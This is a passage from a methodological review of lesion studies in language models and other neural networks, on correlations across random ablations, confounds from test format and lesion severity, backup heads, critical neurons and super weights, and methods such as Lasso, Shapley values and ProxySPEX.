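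Errors shared by two scores can also inflate their correlation. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two measures correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run, and in a simulation an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the measured correlation. This could happen in a lesion study when the tests of two capabilities use the same reading passage or judge.

Judges bring another limit. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that when a single language model rates every answer, reliability can't rise above

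*σ*²(systems) / [*σ*²(systems) + *σ*²(systems × judge)]

however many items there are. The first variance is the real difference between the systems under test, and the second comes from the judge's particular taste for some systems over others. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the limit was 0.80 for a judge from a group of six current models, and 0.60 when the group included three others, one of them deliberately weak. If lesioned models are the systems, a second judge may therefore be worth more than any amount of extra text. Asking the judge to choose between two answers instead of rating each one raised the limit to 0.986, but the answer in first place won 8.6 percentage points more often, so a study needs both orders. Repeating the ratings is a sensible check, provided they really are repeats: at first, 99.8 percent of Anand's came back as stored copies of earlier replies, which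 made the judges look perfectly consistent.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 16.0 percent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Tests that share a format

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce the letter beside it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these steps in two language models by shuffling the letters and leaving the options in place. They trained simple classifiers to predict the model's choice from its internal activity. The classifiers could identify the position of the chosen option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but could identify the letter only later, close to the answer.

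A lesion that breaks the network's ability to match an answer option to its letter will lower multiple-choice scores in history, biology and law together, even if the knowledge is intact and stored in separate places. These capabilities would form a real group, but only because they are tested in the same format. Desai and colleagues found that tests with a common format sometimes agreed more closely than tests of the same concept.

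Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, has the same problem. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) retrained models after unlearning to see whether the knowledge came back. The knowledge returned when scoring used the most probable letter, but much less when scoring used the most probable answer text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that multiple-choice accuracy can also understate the damage some unlearning methods do to free writing.

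Testing each capability in at least two formats helps separate damage to the capability from damage to format handling. If scores on multiple-choice arithmetic decline more closely with those on multiple-choice history than with those on open-ended arithmetic, the grouping probably reflects the format. A test that requires little beyond handling the format also helps. Wong and colleagues used questions that contain their own answer, such as asking the colour of an object just described as white. If a lesion ruins performance on this test, a drop in history scores is weak evidence that it damaged a history module.

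### Lesions found on a single answer

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) shows how much a narrow test can miss. The researchers wanted lesions that would make a model write like a person with aphasia. They prompted 11 models, including chat models and base models without chat training, to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They scored each answer with a classifier trained on patients' transcripts, healthy speech and garbled model output.

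The researchers first silenced each attention head individually and ranked the heads by how much the model's answer then resembled the target type of aphasia. They then silenced heads cumulatively, in that order, until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5. Finally, they restored every head they could while keeping the probability above 0.5. They ran 66 searches across three targets (aphasia in general, halting Broca's aphasia, and fluent but empty Wernicke's aphasia), and 54 succeeded.

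They then gave the lesioned models 337 MMLU questions on global facts and world history, topics unrelated to Cinderella or sandwiches. The median drop in the log-probability of the correct letter was 0.89 nats, so its probability typically fell to about 41 percent of its former value. The drops ranged from −0.03 nats, a slight improvement, to 7.78, and 31 of the 54 lesions caused drops of more than 0.5 nats.

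Part of this drop could be a format effect, since the score also falls when a model stops answering with a letter. But accuracy, which compares only the four letters, fell too. On world history, the Llama-2 models dropped from about 70 percent to between 20 and 27 percent. That is about what guessing would give, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models lost their knowledge of history or the ability to match an answer to its letter.

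The number of silenced heads explains only part of the variation in MMLU drops. Four lesions silenced a single head each, and their drops were zero to two decimal places. The drop of 7.78 nats followed the loss of 372 of 896 heads. Yet silencing 244 heads in GPT-2 XL produced a drop of only 0.21 nats, while silencing 5 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model produced a drop of 2.72.

The search rewarded lesions for causing a particular kind of failure on one prompt. It did not penalize harm to anything else, except that the Cinderella searches checked that most models still answered that they knew the story. Lesions found this way may therefore do wide damage that results on the original prompt don't reveal. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia damaged language more generally on other prompts, but produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 scored answers to them.

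A researcher who selects lesions using one task should measure the performance loss on items the search never used and on unrelated capabilities, and compare it with the loss from silencing the same number of random heads in the same layers. The researcher should also avoid mixing selected lesions with random ones in a damage matrix, because the correlations would partly reflect how the lesions were selected.

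## What a correlation across random lesions estimates

Under two assumptions, the correlation between the damage matrix's columns for two capabilities estimates the cosine of the angle between the capabilities' sensitivity vectors. The cosine is 1 when the damage to the two capabilities is in the same ratio whichever part is removed, and 0 when no part matters to both.

### From damage to sensitivity vectors

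One assumption is that each lesion removes every part independently with the same probability *p*, so *p* is the average dose. The other is that effects add, meaning that removing two parts together costs a capability the sum of what each costs alone. Let *a*ᵢ be the points that arithmetic loses when only part *i* is missing, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if a lesion removes part *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The total damage to arithmetic is then

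*A* = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ

and the damage to code, *B*, is the same sum with code's own losses, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ.

The covariance of *A* and *B* is the average product of their deviations from their means. Multiplying out the two sums gives a term for every pairing of parts. When the two parts differ, the term averages to zero, because the lesion removes or spares each one independently. Only the terms that pair a part with itself remain, and since each *x*ᵢ has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*),

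cov(*A*, *B*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ)

The sum in brackets is the dot product of the sensitivity vectors. By the same argument, the variance of *A* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the sum of the squared *a*ᵢ. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together, so *p*(1 − *p*) cancels:

*r* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / √[(*a*₁² + … + *a*ₙ²) × (*b*₁² + … + *b*ₙ²)]

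This is the formula for the cosine. Suppose a network has three parts. Removing part 1 lowers the arithmetic score by 4 points and the code score by 3, removing part 2 lowers arithmetic by 2 points, and removing part 3 lowers code by 1 point. The dot product is 12, the sums of squares are 20 and 10, and the correlation is 12 / √200 = 0.85. The correlation is high even though the capabilities share only one part, because that part is the most important for both.

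Now suppose that each capability needs 100 equally important parts and that they share 30. The expected correlation is 30 / √(100 × 100) = 0.30. This is also the intersection over minimum (IoMin) of the two sets, while their intersection over union (IoU) is 30 / 170 = 0.18. If code needed 400 parts, including all 100 that arithmetic needs, the correlation would be 100 / √(100 × 400) = 0.50. The correlation can therefore be moderate even when one capability depends entirely on parts that the other also uses.

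The correlation expected by chance can be above zero. If a network has 1,000 parts and two capabilities each depend on a random 100, they will share about 10 by chance, which gives an expected correlation of 0.10 when parts are removed independently. The correlation is positive because independent removal makes some lesions slightly larger than others, which is a mild case of varying dose. If every lesion instead removes the same number of parts, the expected correlation is the ordinary (mean-subtracted) correlation between the sensitivity vectors. It is then zero with 10 shared parts and (30 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.22 with 30.

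### How many lesions it takes

The formula gives the correlation that a study would approach as the number of lesions grows. With *n* lesions, the standard error of the correlation is roughly (1 − *r*²) / √(*n* − 1). For a true correlation of 0.30 and 100 lesions, that is 0.91 / √99, or about 0.09. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then have a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.47, so the capabilities might share anywhere from 11 to 47 parts. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 takes about 920 lesions.

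By the same calculation, the five lesions in the first toy matrix are too few to estimate correlations precisely. The interval around the correlation of 0.93 between arithmetic and code runs from about 0.27 to almost 1, and the interval around the correlation of −0.68 between arithmetic and rhyming includes zero.

The dose cancels out of the expected correlation, but it affects how easily a study can measure that correlation. Suppose each of the 100 parts is worth one point. At a dose of 10 percent, the damage has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 100) = 3 points. On a 100-item test with an error of 4.6 points, the reliability is 0.30, and noise reduces the expected correlation from 0.30 to 0.09, which is no larger than its standard error with 100 lesions. At a dose of 2 percent, the standard deviation is only 1.4 points and the expected correlation is below 0.03.

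### Finding the parts with regression

Very different arrangements of shared parts can produce the same correlation, so the correlation alone doesn't identify which parts are shared. For example, two capabilities might share a single part and each depend on 99 parts of its own. If losing the shared part does 6.5 times as much harm as losing any other, the correlation is 0.30, the same as in the earlier network with 30 minor shared parts. Distinguishing the two networks requires their sensitivity vectors.

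The lesion table and the damage matrix contain the data needed to estimate those vectors. The simplest estimate of *a*ᵢ is the average damage to arithmetic when part *i* is missing minus the average when it is present. Linear regression improves on this by estimating *a*₁ to *a*ₙ together, choosing the values whose sums over the missing parts best match the measured damage. The harm done by other missing parts then no longer counts as noise.

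Finding parts usually takes more data than estimating a correlation. In the example with 100 one-point parts, 1,000 lesions at a 10 percent dose remove each part about 100 times. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.6 points, too large to identify a one-point part reliably. Ordinary regression also needs more lesions than parts.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) used this approach mainly on image classifiers, with plenty of data. The parts they lesioned included filters, which are small groups of weights that respond to patterns in an image. In a small classifier with 2,306 filters, they made 50,000 lesions, each removing a random 10 percent of the filters. For every test image, they used regression to give each filter a score, then added up the scores to predict the effect of new lesions.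 The predicted and actual effects had an average correlation of 0.74, which fell only to 0.68 when the new lesions removed 15 percent. An additive model therefore accounted for roughly half the variation between lesions (0.74² = 0.55), even though the network is far from additive.

In a larger network with 22,720 filters, regression on 100,000 lesions gave a correlation of 0.65, against 0.34 for removing filters one at a time and adding up the results. The likely reason is that regression estimates a filter's contribution when other filters are missing too, which is the situation being predicted.

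Anyone who runs a lesion study can make the same check by setting aside some lesions and predicting their test scores. If the predictions are worse than noise in the scores would explain, either there are too few lesions or the effects don't add.

### Finding attention heads with a few hundred lesions

Regression can work with far fewer lesions if only a few parts matter. Bair and colleagues relied on this when they applied Lasso to six Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights and 512 to 1,920 attention heads. Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the estimates and so sets most of them to zero. In theory, finding *k* important parts among *N* takes a number of lesions proportional to *k* log(*N*/*k*), which grows much more slowly than *N*.

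They chose the heads for each lesion in two ways. Random removal silenced each head with a fixed probability, and balanced removal also ensured that each head was silenced about equally often. The difference matters in small studies. With 100 lesions and a dose of 2 percent, a head is silenced only twice on average, and random removal would never silence about 13 percent of the heads.

After the regression, they silenced the five heads with the largest estimated effects. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, they compared the resulting damage with the damage from silencing heads chosen by two searches that required more work. The table shows the percentage points lost on each task.

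| Search method | Lesions tested | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: remove the worst head, test all again, repeat | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Test each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Random removal and Lasso | 100–400 | 39.5 | 9.4 | 85.4 | 28.3 |
| Balanced removal and Lasso | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

Balanced removal came close to the greedy search on three of the four tasks with a small fraction of the lesions. The table makes it look slightly better than it is. The loss it caused on mathematics averaged 40.6 points over three runs, less than the 48.4 in the table. The researchers also tried several doses and numbers of lesions for each task and kept the most damaging result, but the table leaves out those trials. Running every combination of their suggested starting values separately would take 1,800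 lesions, still well below the greedy search's 5,120.

The damage was quite specific in all six models. The next table gives the results for school mathematics problems and the average loss on four general tests of language, knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Heads | Intact mathematics score | Loss on mathematics | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 32.9 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
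| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 65.7 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 78.5 | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | 63.5 | 31.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 82.6 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | 45.8 | 23.3 | 0.2 |

Code was more variable. Silencing five heads cost between 6.9 and 49.0 points on programming problems, and up to 3.7 on the general tests.

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate capabilities in fewer heads, but the mathematics results support this only weakly. In the Llama models, removing five heads lowers the intact score by 69 percent in the smallest model, 62 percent in the next and 52 percent in the largest. But five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, so these losses are not directly comparable.

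The method is much better at causing damage than at identifying the heads responsible. Bair and colleagues tested each head once, treated the top five mathematics heads as the correct answer, and checked how many of them their method found. It found a third on average with 100 lesions and just over half with 300. This is far better than chance, but the method misses too many heads for its lists to be a good way to compare capabilities. If two capabilities used exactly the same five heads and each search independently found a third of them, the two lists would share about half a correct head on average.

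The figure is low partly because most of the top five heads hardly matter. Two heads in neighbouring layers account for a 35-point drop in mathematics. An earlier study of how the model does sums had already identified both and found that one mostly attends to the first number and the other to the second.

### Universal heads and a multiple-choice head

The search selected some heads for almost every task, and Bair and colleagues removed these universal heads from the task-specific lists. They were in the first two layers, usually among the last heads in the layer, and appeared in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models. Silencing one such head in the 8-billion-weight Llama model lowered its scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests. The model repeated a sentence from its working over and over, and answered every problem on one programming test with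 a function that checks for prime numbers. Swearing and rhyming hardly changed, so these heads are not strictly universal, but a part with entries this large can dominate the cosine between most pairs of capabilities.

The sharing was narrower in the two smaller Llama models. Bair and colleagues used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to look for attention heads responsible for dangerous knowledge. In the 3-billion-weight model, silencing one head in the first layer reduced the biology score from 64.5 to 23.4 percent, and the chemistry and cybersecurity scores also fell to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. The MMLU score fell from 60.4 to 23.7 percent, but school mathematics fell by only 1.3 points and code by 0.8.

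The head probably handles something about the format of these questions. Bair and colleagues call it a knowledge-based multiple-choice head, and "knowledge-based" matters because scores on a science test that is also multiple-choice didn't fall. They found no such head in the 8-billion-weight model. A damage matrix from the smaller model could therefore show a tight group of WMDP and MMLU subjects that a larger model of the same family lacks.

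### When effects do not add

The 3-billion-weight model had a second head that did nearly the same thing. Silencing one of the pair lowered the MMLU score by 36.7 points, and silencing the other lowered it by 35.9. These effects must overlap, because their sum of 72.6 points is more than the intact model's score of 60.4. Either the score reaches its floor, or both heads belong to one chain that fails when any link is missing. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also reports overlap between sets of heads. In four models, the effect of removing five heads that help continue a repeated sequence and the effect of separately removing the rest of their group added up to much more than the effect of removing the whole group.

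Backups cause the opposite problem. Suppose either of two parts can do a job, and the arithmetic score drops 20 points only if both are removed. Removing either part alone has no effect, so both have a zero in the sensitivity vector. But random lesions sometimes remove both, so regression estimates an effect of 20*p* for each part. An additive model can explain 2*p* / (1 + *p*) of the variance.

| Dose | Lesions that remove both parts | Estimated loss for each part | Variation explained |
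|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4 points | 4% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 2 points | 18% |
| 50% | 1 in 4 | 10 points | 67% |

When effects don't add, regression thus estimates a part's effect averaged over the damage to other parts. Game theorists use the same idea to measure a player's power in a coalition. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) derives such an index from the best additive approximation to a game whose players join independently. The estimates therefore depend on the dose. Repeating a study at twice the dose is a simple test for backups, since an additive effect stays the same and the effect of a part in a backup pair doubles.

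The correlation between capabilities includes these joint effects too. For independent removal, the covariance becomes

cov(*A*, *B*) = *p*(1 − *p*) Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ + *p*²(1 − *p*)² Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*b*ᵢⱼ + …

where *a*ᵢ is now the average effect of losing part *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the average extra loss from removing parts *i* and *j* together. Later terms cover groups of three or more. If two capabilities depended only on the same backup pair, their damage would have a correlation of 1, although removing parts one at a time would show no effect on either. This is a real advantage of random lesions, but the dose has to be large enough for both parts to go missing in a reasonable number of them.

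Researchers have studied backups most closely in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three heads that mainly supply the name reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

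Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement of one part at a time in the intact network. They therefore remove the known heads first, then test every other head to see which ones now have a larger effect. Given one true backup and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94 percent of the time, against 67 percent for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups. The method needs only about two tests per head, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove first.

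Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups are dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a part that was already opposing the main one, and that its opposition weakens as the main signal does. They gradually weakened the signal behind true-or-false judgements in four models and measured how much 81 later units contributed. The contributions of 68 units changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal's strength, and most of those units opposed the signal. This relationship held within the signal's natural range and levelled off beyond it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved this way.

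Whether the second part is a dormant backup or opposes the main signal, a lesion study faces interactions, because the part's contribution depends on whether the first is present. But its role affects how easy it is to find. Removing a dormant backup from the intact network doesn't change the score, while removing a part that opposes the main signal should improve it slightly. It is therefore worth checking small negative entries in a sensitivity vector before dismissing them as noise.

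### Averaging over many combinations

Shapley values, another idea from game theory, divide the network's performance among its parts. The researcher removes all the parts one at a time in random order, records how much performance changes with each removal, and averages each part's changes over many orders. With the backup pair, removing the first part has no effect and removing the other lowers performance by 20 points, so each part gets an average of 10. The values always add up to the performance lost when all the parts are removed. When many parts can replace one another, each gets a small value even if the group is essential.

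*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared this method with single lesions in a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 alone had almost no effect, but it ranked first in importance by Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders. Cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other single connection, which would be surprising if the neuron were unimportant.

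This happens because neuron 0, when active, makes the player do nothing. Its connection to itself inhibits it, and without this connection, input from another neuron activates it and the player freezes. Cutting that input as well restores performance. Removing the whole neuron is also harmless, because it can then no longer freeze the player. Neurologists call this kind of recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect. An additive model that assigns a harmful effect to cutting the self-connection and no effect to cutting the input can't represent it, because it predicts that cutting both is as harmful as cutting the self-connection alone.

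Estimating Shapley values from 1,000 orders in a model with 1,024 heads would take about a million tests. Shapley values also give equal weight to every amount of damage, from a nearly intact network to one with almost nothing left. In a large language model, most capabilities will fail long before half the heads are gone, so a Shapley value would largely describe a network that no longer works. A single value per part doesn't show which parts interact, either. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated interactions separately for pairs of connections, but this took so much computation that they used 100 orders instead of 1,000.

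### Modelling the interactions

The regression can also include interactions, but there are many to consider: 1,024 heads form more than 500,000 pairs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search by assuming that parts with an important joint effect also tend to have important effects in smaller groups or alone. The method fits a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and then extracts the interactions from the trees. In tests on language and images, which removed words and image patches instead of parts of the network, over 80 percent of the effects that this assumption predicts were among the largest.

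The ProxySPEX paper applied its method to attention heads in the 8-billion-weight Llama model, three layers at a time. For each set of 96 heads, it tested 5,000 random subsets on 120 history questions, which took about two and a half hours on one processor, and used the results to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, the model did better with the heads chosen by ProxySPEX than with those chosen by Lasso. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers, so an additive model is likely to miss more there.

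Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on their own problem, which was to find five heads whose loss damages mathematics. Removing the heads that ProxySPEX found with 500 lesions in three layers lowered the model's score by 41.9 points. Removing the heads that their method found with 300 lesions across the whole model lowered it by 41.1. They conclude that they don't need to model interactions. That is fair for their purpose, but the comparison is a weak test of ProxySPEX, because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of lesions and performance on the task depends mostly on two heads.

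To group capabilities, it makes sense to start with the additive model and add interactions where its predictions fail. ProxySPEX can help find these interactions, but Butler and colleagues warn that it does poorly when parts interact without having effects individually or in smaller groups. Two parts that back each other up come close to this case at low doses, because removing only one has little effect.

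## How overall severity makes unrelated capabilities look linked

Some lesions do more overall damage than others. All capabilities then tend to get worse under the same lesions, so two of them can have a correlation close to 1 even if they depend on almost entirely different parts. This happens when lesions differ in dose, and also at a fixed dose when a few parts matter to every capability.

### When the dose varies

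The derivation of the correlation assumed that every lesion has the same dose. Suppose instead that the dose *p* varies between lesions, and that each lesion removes every part independently with its own probability *p*. At a given dose, the average damage to arithmetic is *p*(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ), and the average damage to code is *p*(*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ). Both averages go up and down with *p*, which adds a second term to the covariance:

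cov(*A*, *B*) = mean of *p*(1 − *p*) × (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) + Var(*p*) × (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ) × (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ)

The first term is the earlier one, averaged over the doses. The second multiplies the two capabilities' total sensitivities and is positive whenever damage can reduce both capabilities, even if they share no parts.

Suppose two capabilities each depend on 100 parts and share none of them. Each missing part raises the loss on its capability by 0.01 nats, so each capability has a total sensitivity of 1 nat. If the dose *p* varies uniformly between 0 and 50 percent, its variance is 0.5² / 12 = 0.02083, and the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16667.

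covariance = 0.16667 × 0 + 0.02083 × 1 × 1 = 0.02083

variance of each = 0.16667 × 100 × 0.01² + 0.02083 × 1² = 0.02250

*r* = 0.02083 / 0.02250 ≈ 0.93

If two capabilities shared no parts, their correlation would be zero at a fixed dose but 0.93 when the dose varied. With a varying dose, it would rise to only 0.95 if they shared 30 of their 100 parts, and to 1 if they shared all of them. A little noise in the scores would hide these differences.

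The problem gets worse as a capability depends on more and smaller parts. With ten parts worth 0.1 nats each, the correlation between the two unrelated capabilities is 0.56, and with 1,000 parts worth 0.001 nats each, it is 0.99. When there are many small parts, the random differences in which ones a lesion hits mostly average out, so the dose determines most of the damage to both capabilities. Studies that remove individual weights or neurons are therefore more prone to this problem than studies that remove a few attention heads.

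Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, show how much of the damage a single severity scale can explain. They damaged eight language models in seven ways, including adding noise, zeroing weights, removing neurons and applying standard compression methods. At each of several doses they tested 16 tasks in four answer formats. They then fitted a simple formula to the share of ability that remained on each test, corrected for guessing:

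remaining ability = exp(−*n* × *h*)

Here *h* is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every test, and *n* is the test's fragility, which is the same at every dose. The formula explained 87 to 95 percent of the variation for noise, zeroing and neuron removal, and 74 to 88 percent for random layer removal.

The study's design favours this result, because the doses covered a wide range and the random damage had no particular target. But a damage matrix that mixes doses has the same design, so most of its variation may come from severity too. The result also applies mainly to short answers. In tests of four tasks with long answers, such as writing code, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order of fragility.

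Variation in severity can also create false groups of capabilities. Wang and Bagci found that tests that made the model write its answer twice were typically 8 times as fragile as tests that let it choose from a list. Suppose a researcher tests two capabilities with lists, at a fragility of 1, and two others with answers written twice, at a fragility of 8, while *h* varies evenly from 0 to 2. Under the formula, losses have a correlation of 1 within each pair and 0.71 across pairs. A clustering program would find two groups, although only the overall strength of the damage varied.

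### When one part matters to everything

Now hold the dose at 10 percent and keep the same two capabilities, each with 100 parts of its own. Add one universal part that costs both of them 0.5 nats when it is missing. With a fixed dose, the correlation is again the cosine of the sensitivity vectors:

*r* = 0.5² / (100 × 0.01² + 0.5²) = 0.25 / 0.26 ≈ 0.96

The dose cancels out of the correlation, so using a different fixed dose wouldn't change it. Even a universal part worth 0.1 nats, as much as ten ordinary parts, would give a correlation of 0.50.

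A plot of the two losses against each other would show two clusters. Nine in ten lesions spare the universal part and raise the loss on each capability by about 0.10 nats. The rest remove it and raise each loss by about 0.60 nats. The correlation within each cluster is zero. The overall correlation of 0.96 is correct in the sense that both capabilities need the universal part, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about the other 200 parts.

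The universal heads that Bair and colleagues found are parts of this kind, but a universal part can be as small as a single weight. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed between one and six weights in each of five models, at positions that earlier researchers had identified. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each next word (or piece of a word). They also measured accuracy on school science questions with four options and sentence-completion questions with two.

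| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Science accuracy | Completion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 13 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 | 61.6 → 49.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 2 | 10 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 | 67.5 → 62.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 6 | 9 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 | 73.5 → 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 | 75.3 → 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 | 73.9 → 48.2 |

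Zeroing one of Mistral's roughly 7 billion weights reduces it to guessing on both tests. If each lesion in a study zeroed a random 10 percent of the weights, one lesion in ten would include that weight on average, as in the invented example.

The size of the problem depends on the score used. OLMo 7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, a loss of 8.4 nats per word, but its accuracy fell by only 13 and 5 points. The model could no longer predict ordinary text, but it still ranked the answer options fairly well. This lesion would be an extreme outlier in a damage matrix of log-probabilities on ordinary text, but unremarkable in a matrix of accuracies.

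The dangerous weights aren't always the largest ones. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest candidates in each of five other models, they measured no effect. But those models may still be vulnerable to other damage. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is also among the 21 models in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, where removing 11 neurons raised its perplexity from 12 to 401.

That study searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, and the sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons. As with parts that back each other up, the damage often appears only when the whole set is missing. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights and four critical neurons, removing any one raised the loss by at most 0.03 nats per word, removing any three raised it by at most 0.33, and removing all four raised it by 11.4. If each lesion removes neurons independently, about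 one lesion in 10,000 removes all four at a dose of 10 percent, but one in 16 does at 50 percent. Collapse can therefore be rare at one dose and dominate the results at another. Removing a whole matrix is riskier, because it removes all of that matrix's critical neurons at once.

Three of the models, with 70 to 72 billion weights each, scored zero on all seven tests after losing three to seven neurons. The tests covered knowledge, science, code, mathematics, factual questions and following instructions. Guessing would have scored above zero on the multiple-choice tests, so the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. When every score falls to zero, each loss equals the intact model's score. One of these models had scored 96 percent on grade-school mathematics in several languages and 29 percent on graduate-level science, so its row in the damage matrix would show losses of 96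 and 29 points. A few such rows would make capabilities look similar if the intact model happened to be equally good at them.

The same thing happens in models that also take images. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a critical set of four neurons, two near the start of the language model and two near the end. The set was the same whatever kind of object the pictures showed. Removing four random neurons had a negligible effect.

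### The same dose can cause very different harm

Lesions with the same dose can differ a lot in severity even when no single part of the model is critical. Roll and colleagues found that lesions in roughly the last 30 percent of a model's layers had almost no effect on any symptom of language loss, while lesions in earlier layers had much larger effects. A damage matrix that mixes early and late layers will therefore contain some rows with losses everywhere and others with hardly any, even if every lesion zeroes the same share of the matrix it targets.

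This may partly explain another of their results. They measured how common each symptom was at each depth and correlated these depth profiles. The average correlation was 0.52 for symptoms of the same broad class, such as problems with grammar. It was still 0.23 for symptoms of different classes, as we would expect if all symptoms become rarer in the last layers.

Chance also affects accuracy. When Wang and Bagci repeated the same kind of random damage at the same dose, accuracy on a given test typically changed by about 12 points. Some of that change may be noise in the test, but some probably reflects which weights were damaged.

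### Signs of the confound

Principal component analysis is a good place to start. Its first component is the weighted combination of columns that accounts for the most variation between lesions, and each capability's weight in it is called a loading. If severity dominates the matrix, the first component accounts for a large share of the variation, and every capability's loading has the same sign. With ten unrelated capabilities and the varying doses of the earlier example, that share would be 93 percent.

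The signs of the loadings on the first component matter as much as its share of the variance. In the toy matrix of five lesions at the start, the first component accounts for 82 percent of the variance, but rhyming loads on it with the opposite sign from arithmetic and code. Adding the sixth lesion, which lowers all three capabilities by 90 points, raises the share to 93 percent and gives all three loadings the same sign.

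The first component has loadings of one sign whenever all the correlations are positive. Overall severity can produce this pattern, but so can capabilities with partly overlapping modules. Comparing the loadings with each capability's average loss helps distinguish the two. If only the dose matters, a component computed from the raw losses will have loadings roughly proportional to those averages.

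Another check is to recompute the correlations using only lesions with the same or very nearly the same dose. If the correlations shrink a lot, the dose was producing them. In the example with no shared parts, the correlation is still 0.31 even when the doses range only from 20 to 30 percent. That is about what two capabilities would have at a fixed dose if they shared 30 of their 100 parts.

A researcher can check whether a few catastrophic lesions produce the correlation by plotting the losses of two capabilities against each other and looking for a separate cluster of points. Removing a fixed share of the worst lesions is less reliable. In the example with a universal part, removing the worst 5 percent would leave half of the lesions that hit that part, and the correlation would still be about 0.93. Rank correlation is more informative here because it doesn't depend on how far the separate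 cluster is from the other points.

| Check | Dose varies, no shared parts | Fixed dose, one universal part | Fixed dose, 93 of 100 parts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across all lesions | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Rank correlation | Above 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Correlation at a single dose | 0 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Correlation without lesions that hit the universal part | Does not apply | 0 | Does not apply |

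Most researchers hope to find what the last column describes, but no single check distinguishes it from both of the others. Rank correlation does not rule out the effect of varying doses, and fixing the dose does not rule out the universal part.

Reading the damaged model's output also helps, because garbled text points to a general collapse. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, one search method that aggressively maximised the classifier's score for the intended type of aphasia failed in 19 of 42 cases, and in 12 of those the output was garbled.

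Large differences between repeated random lesions may also be a sign that some sets of units are critical and others redundant. Yang and colleagues give this explanation for why zeroing units produced less stable results than adding noise.

### A difference that survives matching on severity

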